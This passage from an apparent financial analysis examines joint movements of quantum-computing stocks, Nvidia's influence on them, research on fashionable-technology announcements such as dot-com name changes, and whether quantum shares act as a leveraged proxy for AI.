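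Results from one company can have the same effect on the others. IonQ's strong quarter lifted Rigetti by 18 per cent on 6 November. Rigetti rose another 9.36 per cent on Monday 9 November, according to *Quantum Computing Stocks Surge Sector-Wide* (Scott, 2026). The next day Rigetti published disappointing results, so investors who had treated IonQ's sales as good news about Rigetti's were wrong.

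### How common large joint moves are

IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave all rose or all fell by 5 per cent or more on at least six of the 25 trading days from 30 October to 4 December 2026. They rose on two of those days and fell on four. Technology shares were volatile in this period, so the proportion would be lower in an ordinary month. The count may be too high because some figures come from midday reports, or too low because it includes only days with figures for all three companies.

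QUBT's volatility of 88 per cent a year implies a typical daily move of about 5.5 per cent (88 divided by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year). If its returns followed a bell curve, QUBT would gain 10 per cent or more on roughly nine days in a normal year. The other quantum shares would often rise on the same days.

Very large moves in these shares are evidently more common than a bell curve suggests, and they tend to come close together. QUBT gained 29.3 per cent over 14 and 15 April 2026, a two-day gain that the same bell curve predicts about once in eight years. Five weeks later, it gained 28.8 per cent over 21 and 22 May, when the news was about government money.

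Lists of the times Nvidia moved quantum shares, including the table above, exaggerate its influence because people remember the announcements after which shares jumped and forget the ones after which little happened. In July 2026, for example, Nvidia released its decoder for colour codes and advertised up to 347 times fewer logical errors, far more than the threefold gain it had advertised in April. IonQ's shares fell 39 per cent in the month to 29 July. The decoder surely did not cause that fall, but its release would be left off a list of Nvidia news that lifted quantum shares.

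Some matches will also arise by chance. Suppose Nvidia makes news relevant to quantum computing on 12 days a year, and quantum shares move together by at least 5 per cent on one trading day in ten. Even if Nvidia had no influence, the two would coincide about once a year, or about twice between January 2025 and November 2026. Also counting moves on the day after the news would nearly double that number.

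The January 2025 fall cannot have been a coincidence of this kind. The losses that day were at least seven times a typical daily move, and they began straight after Huang's remark. He had also been talking about when useful quantum computers would arrive, and the shares' value depends on that date. The smaller moves, such as the 3 to 5 per cent gains on the day after the NVQLink announcement, are well within the normal range for these shares on days without news.

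A fair test would list all of Nvidia's quantum announcements, without looking at share prices, and then measure the abnormal return after each. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) takes this approach to AI, listing releases of open and closed models and tracking share prices and government bond yields from 15 days before each one. Tracking quantum shares from before each announcement would capture any rise in anticipation, like the one before Quantum Day. Some of the paper's bond estimates also remove the effects of news sentiment and of the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. A similar adjustment would help with April 2026, when hopes of peace in Iran were lifting risky shares.

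### Research on fashionable announcements

The best-known evidence that investors will pay for a company's association with a fashionable technology comes from the dot-com boom. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (*A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, 2001) studied 95 companies that adopted internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The shares earned an average abnormal return of about 74 per cent in the ten days around the announcement of the new name. Companies with little involvement in the internet gained about as much as those whose business depended on it.

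These gains did not fade afterwards, and Cooper and colleagues called them permanent. However, they studied companies that changed their names before internet shares crashed in 2000, so "permanent" can only mean that the gains outlasted the announcement while the boom continued. Rau later wrote that in hot markets investors buy companies with "even a vague connection to the hot industry". Quantum Corp's 23 per cent rise in March 2025 may be an example, though a single day's gain could have had another cause.

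Similarly, when the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea announced in December 2017 that it would become Long Blockchain, its shares nearly tripled in a day. Researchers have since found abnormal gains around cryptocurrency-related name changes in general. Among companies that took environmental names, only those not previously associated with green business saw large gains, which fits the idea that the name itself attracts buyers.

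Another, more rational explanation is that investors may see a new name as a sign that a company is about to change what it does. Other research on dot-com names found larger gains when the company combined the new name with strategic investments, as one would expect if investors were paying partly for the plans behind it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Cooper and colleagues that involvement in the internet made no difference, although a company's existing business differs from its new investments.

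Ising differs from a company name change in two ways. Unless it signals new plans, a new name should add almost nothing to a company's profits, so a large and lasting gain is good evidence that investors overpaid. Ising is a working product that may reduce some companies' costs, so some gain was justified. A company can also time a name change for when investors are most excited, whereas IonQ and QUBT did not decide when Nvidia would release Ising. The launch is therefore a cleaner event to study, although Nvidia released Ising on World Quantum Day.

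The comparison with a name change works best for the companies that had least use for Ising. QUBT, for example, earned an abnormal return of 20 per cent or more in two days. The companies on Nvidia's lists did no better than the others over those two days, much as companies with real internet businesses did no better than the others that took dot-com names in 1998 and 1999. But QUBT's abnormal return was less than a third of the average for companies that took a dot-com name, and it includes the effect of other quantum news.

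Studies of AI announcements find much smaller effects. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models. The records cover 380 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) between January 2024 and April 2026. They measured the growth of AI use from weekly growth in tokens, spending and users, then estimated how closely each company's shares moved with that measure.

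The most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7 per cent over five days around releases by the leading AI laboratories. Adjusting for known patterns in share returns, such as company size and momentum effects, reduced the gap to 0.9 per cent, which was only weakly significant. Other model releases had less effect. Borri and colleagues also cite Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found that the companies most exposed to AI gained about 5 per cent relative to the least exposed after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT.

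QUBT's abnormal return in April 2026 was more than ten times the 1.7 per cent that Borri and colleagues found. Part of the gap is inevitable because they compared large groups of companies, weighted by market value, in which one company's jump has little effect on the average. QUBT's share price also typically moves three times as much in a day as the average effect they measured. Their results still give a rough idea of how much a major AI release usually changes the value of established businesses.

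*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measures abnormal returns from the day before to the day after announcements about AI agents in early 2026. Around 24 February, trading volume roughly doubled both at companies that sell services and in a comparison group. Investors did distinguish between companies, as prices fell most at those whose revenue the agents threatened most directly. The paper calls this result exploratory, and its sample is small. After the Ising launch, by contrast, both volume and prices rose sharply at companies with very different uses for the software.

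### Whether quantum shares are a proxy for AI

Analysts describe quantum shares as a leveraged bet on AI, according to Scott. If they are right, quantum shares should rise and fall with AI shares, but by larger percentages, regardless of what is happening in quantum computing.

The clearest support comes from days when quantum shares moved after news unrelated to quantum computing. On 30 October 2026 IonQ fell 8 per cent, and D-Wave and Rigetti 7 per cent, after Intel forecast lower revenue and Amazon reported heavy spending on AI infrastructure. Other news that day was, if anything, encouraging for quantum companies. Intel had agreed to buy the quantum software company Classiq for a reported $2.3 billion, and sales at Amazon's cloud business, which rents out IonQ's computers, had grown by 39 per cent. Three weeks later, Huang's return lifted shares in chipmakers, cloud companies and quantum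 companies together.

Scott gives no correlations, but two can be worked out for individual companies. PortfoliosLab found that the S&P 500 explains 31 per cent of the variation in Infleqtion's returns, which implies a correlation of 0.56. QUBT's correlation with the Nasdaq was about 0.66 over the ten sessions before the Ising launch, but with so few sessions, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.91.

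Neither correlation measures AI sentiment specifically, since the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq also respond to other factors, such as interest rates and wars. It would be better to test whether quantum shares still move with those of AI companies after removing the effect of the general market. The measure that Borri and colleagues derived from AI use could help, because it does not depend on share prices.

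The AI-proxy claim does not explain the days when quantum shares moved independently of the wider market. On 11 June 2025, QUBT rose by about a third while the S&P 500 was flat. On 21 August 2026, five quantum shares rose by at least 7 per cent while the Nasdaq 100 was almost unchanged, and on the morning of 23 September, IonQ rose while the S&P 500 and the Defiance fund were slightly down. Most of the gain on the first two days after the Ising launch was also independent of the market, because the Nasdaq's rise explains only about a quarter of QUBT's gain.

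Quantum shares are also a poor substitute for AI shares over longer periods. By 24 November 2026, D-Wave had fallen 74 per cent since the start of the year, Rigetti 66 per cent, QUBT 57 per cent and IonQ 50 per cent, while the Nasdaq 100 was slightly up. An investor who had bought them as a bet on AI would have lost money in the sell-offs and missed AI companies' gains earlier in the year.
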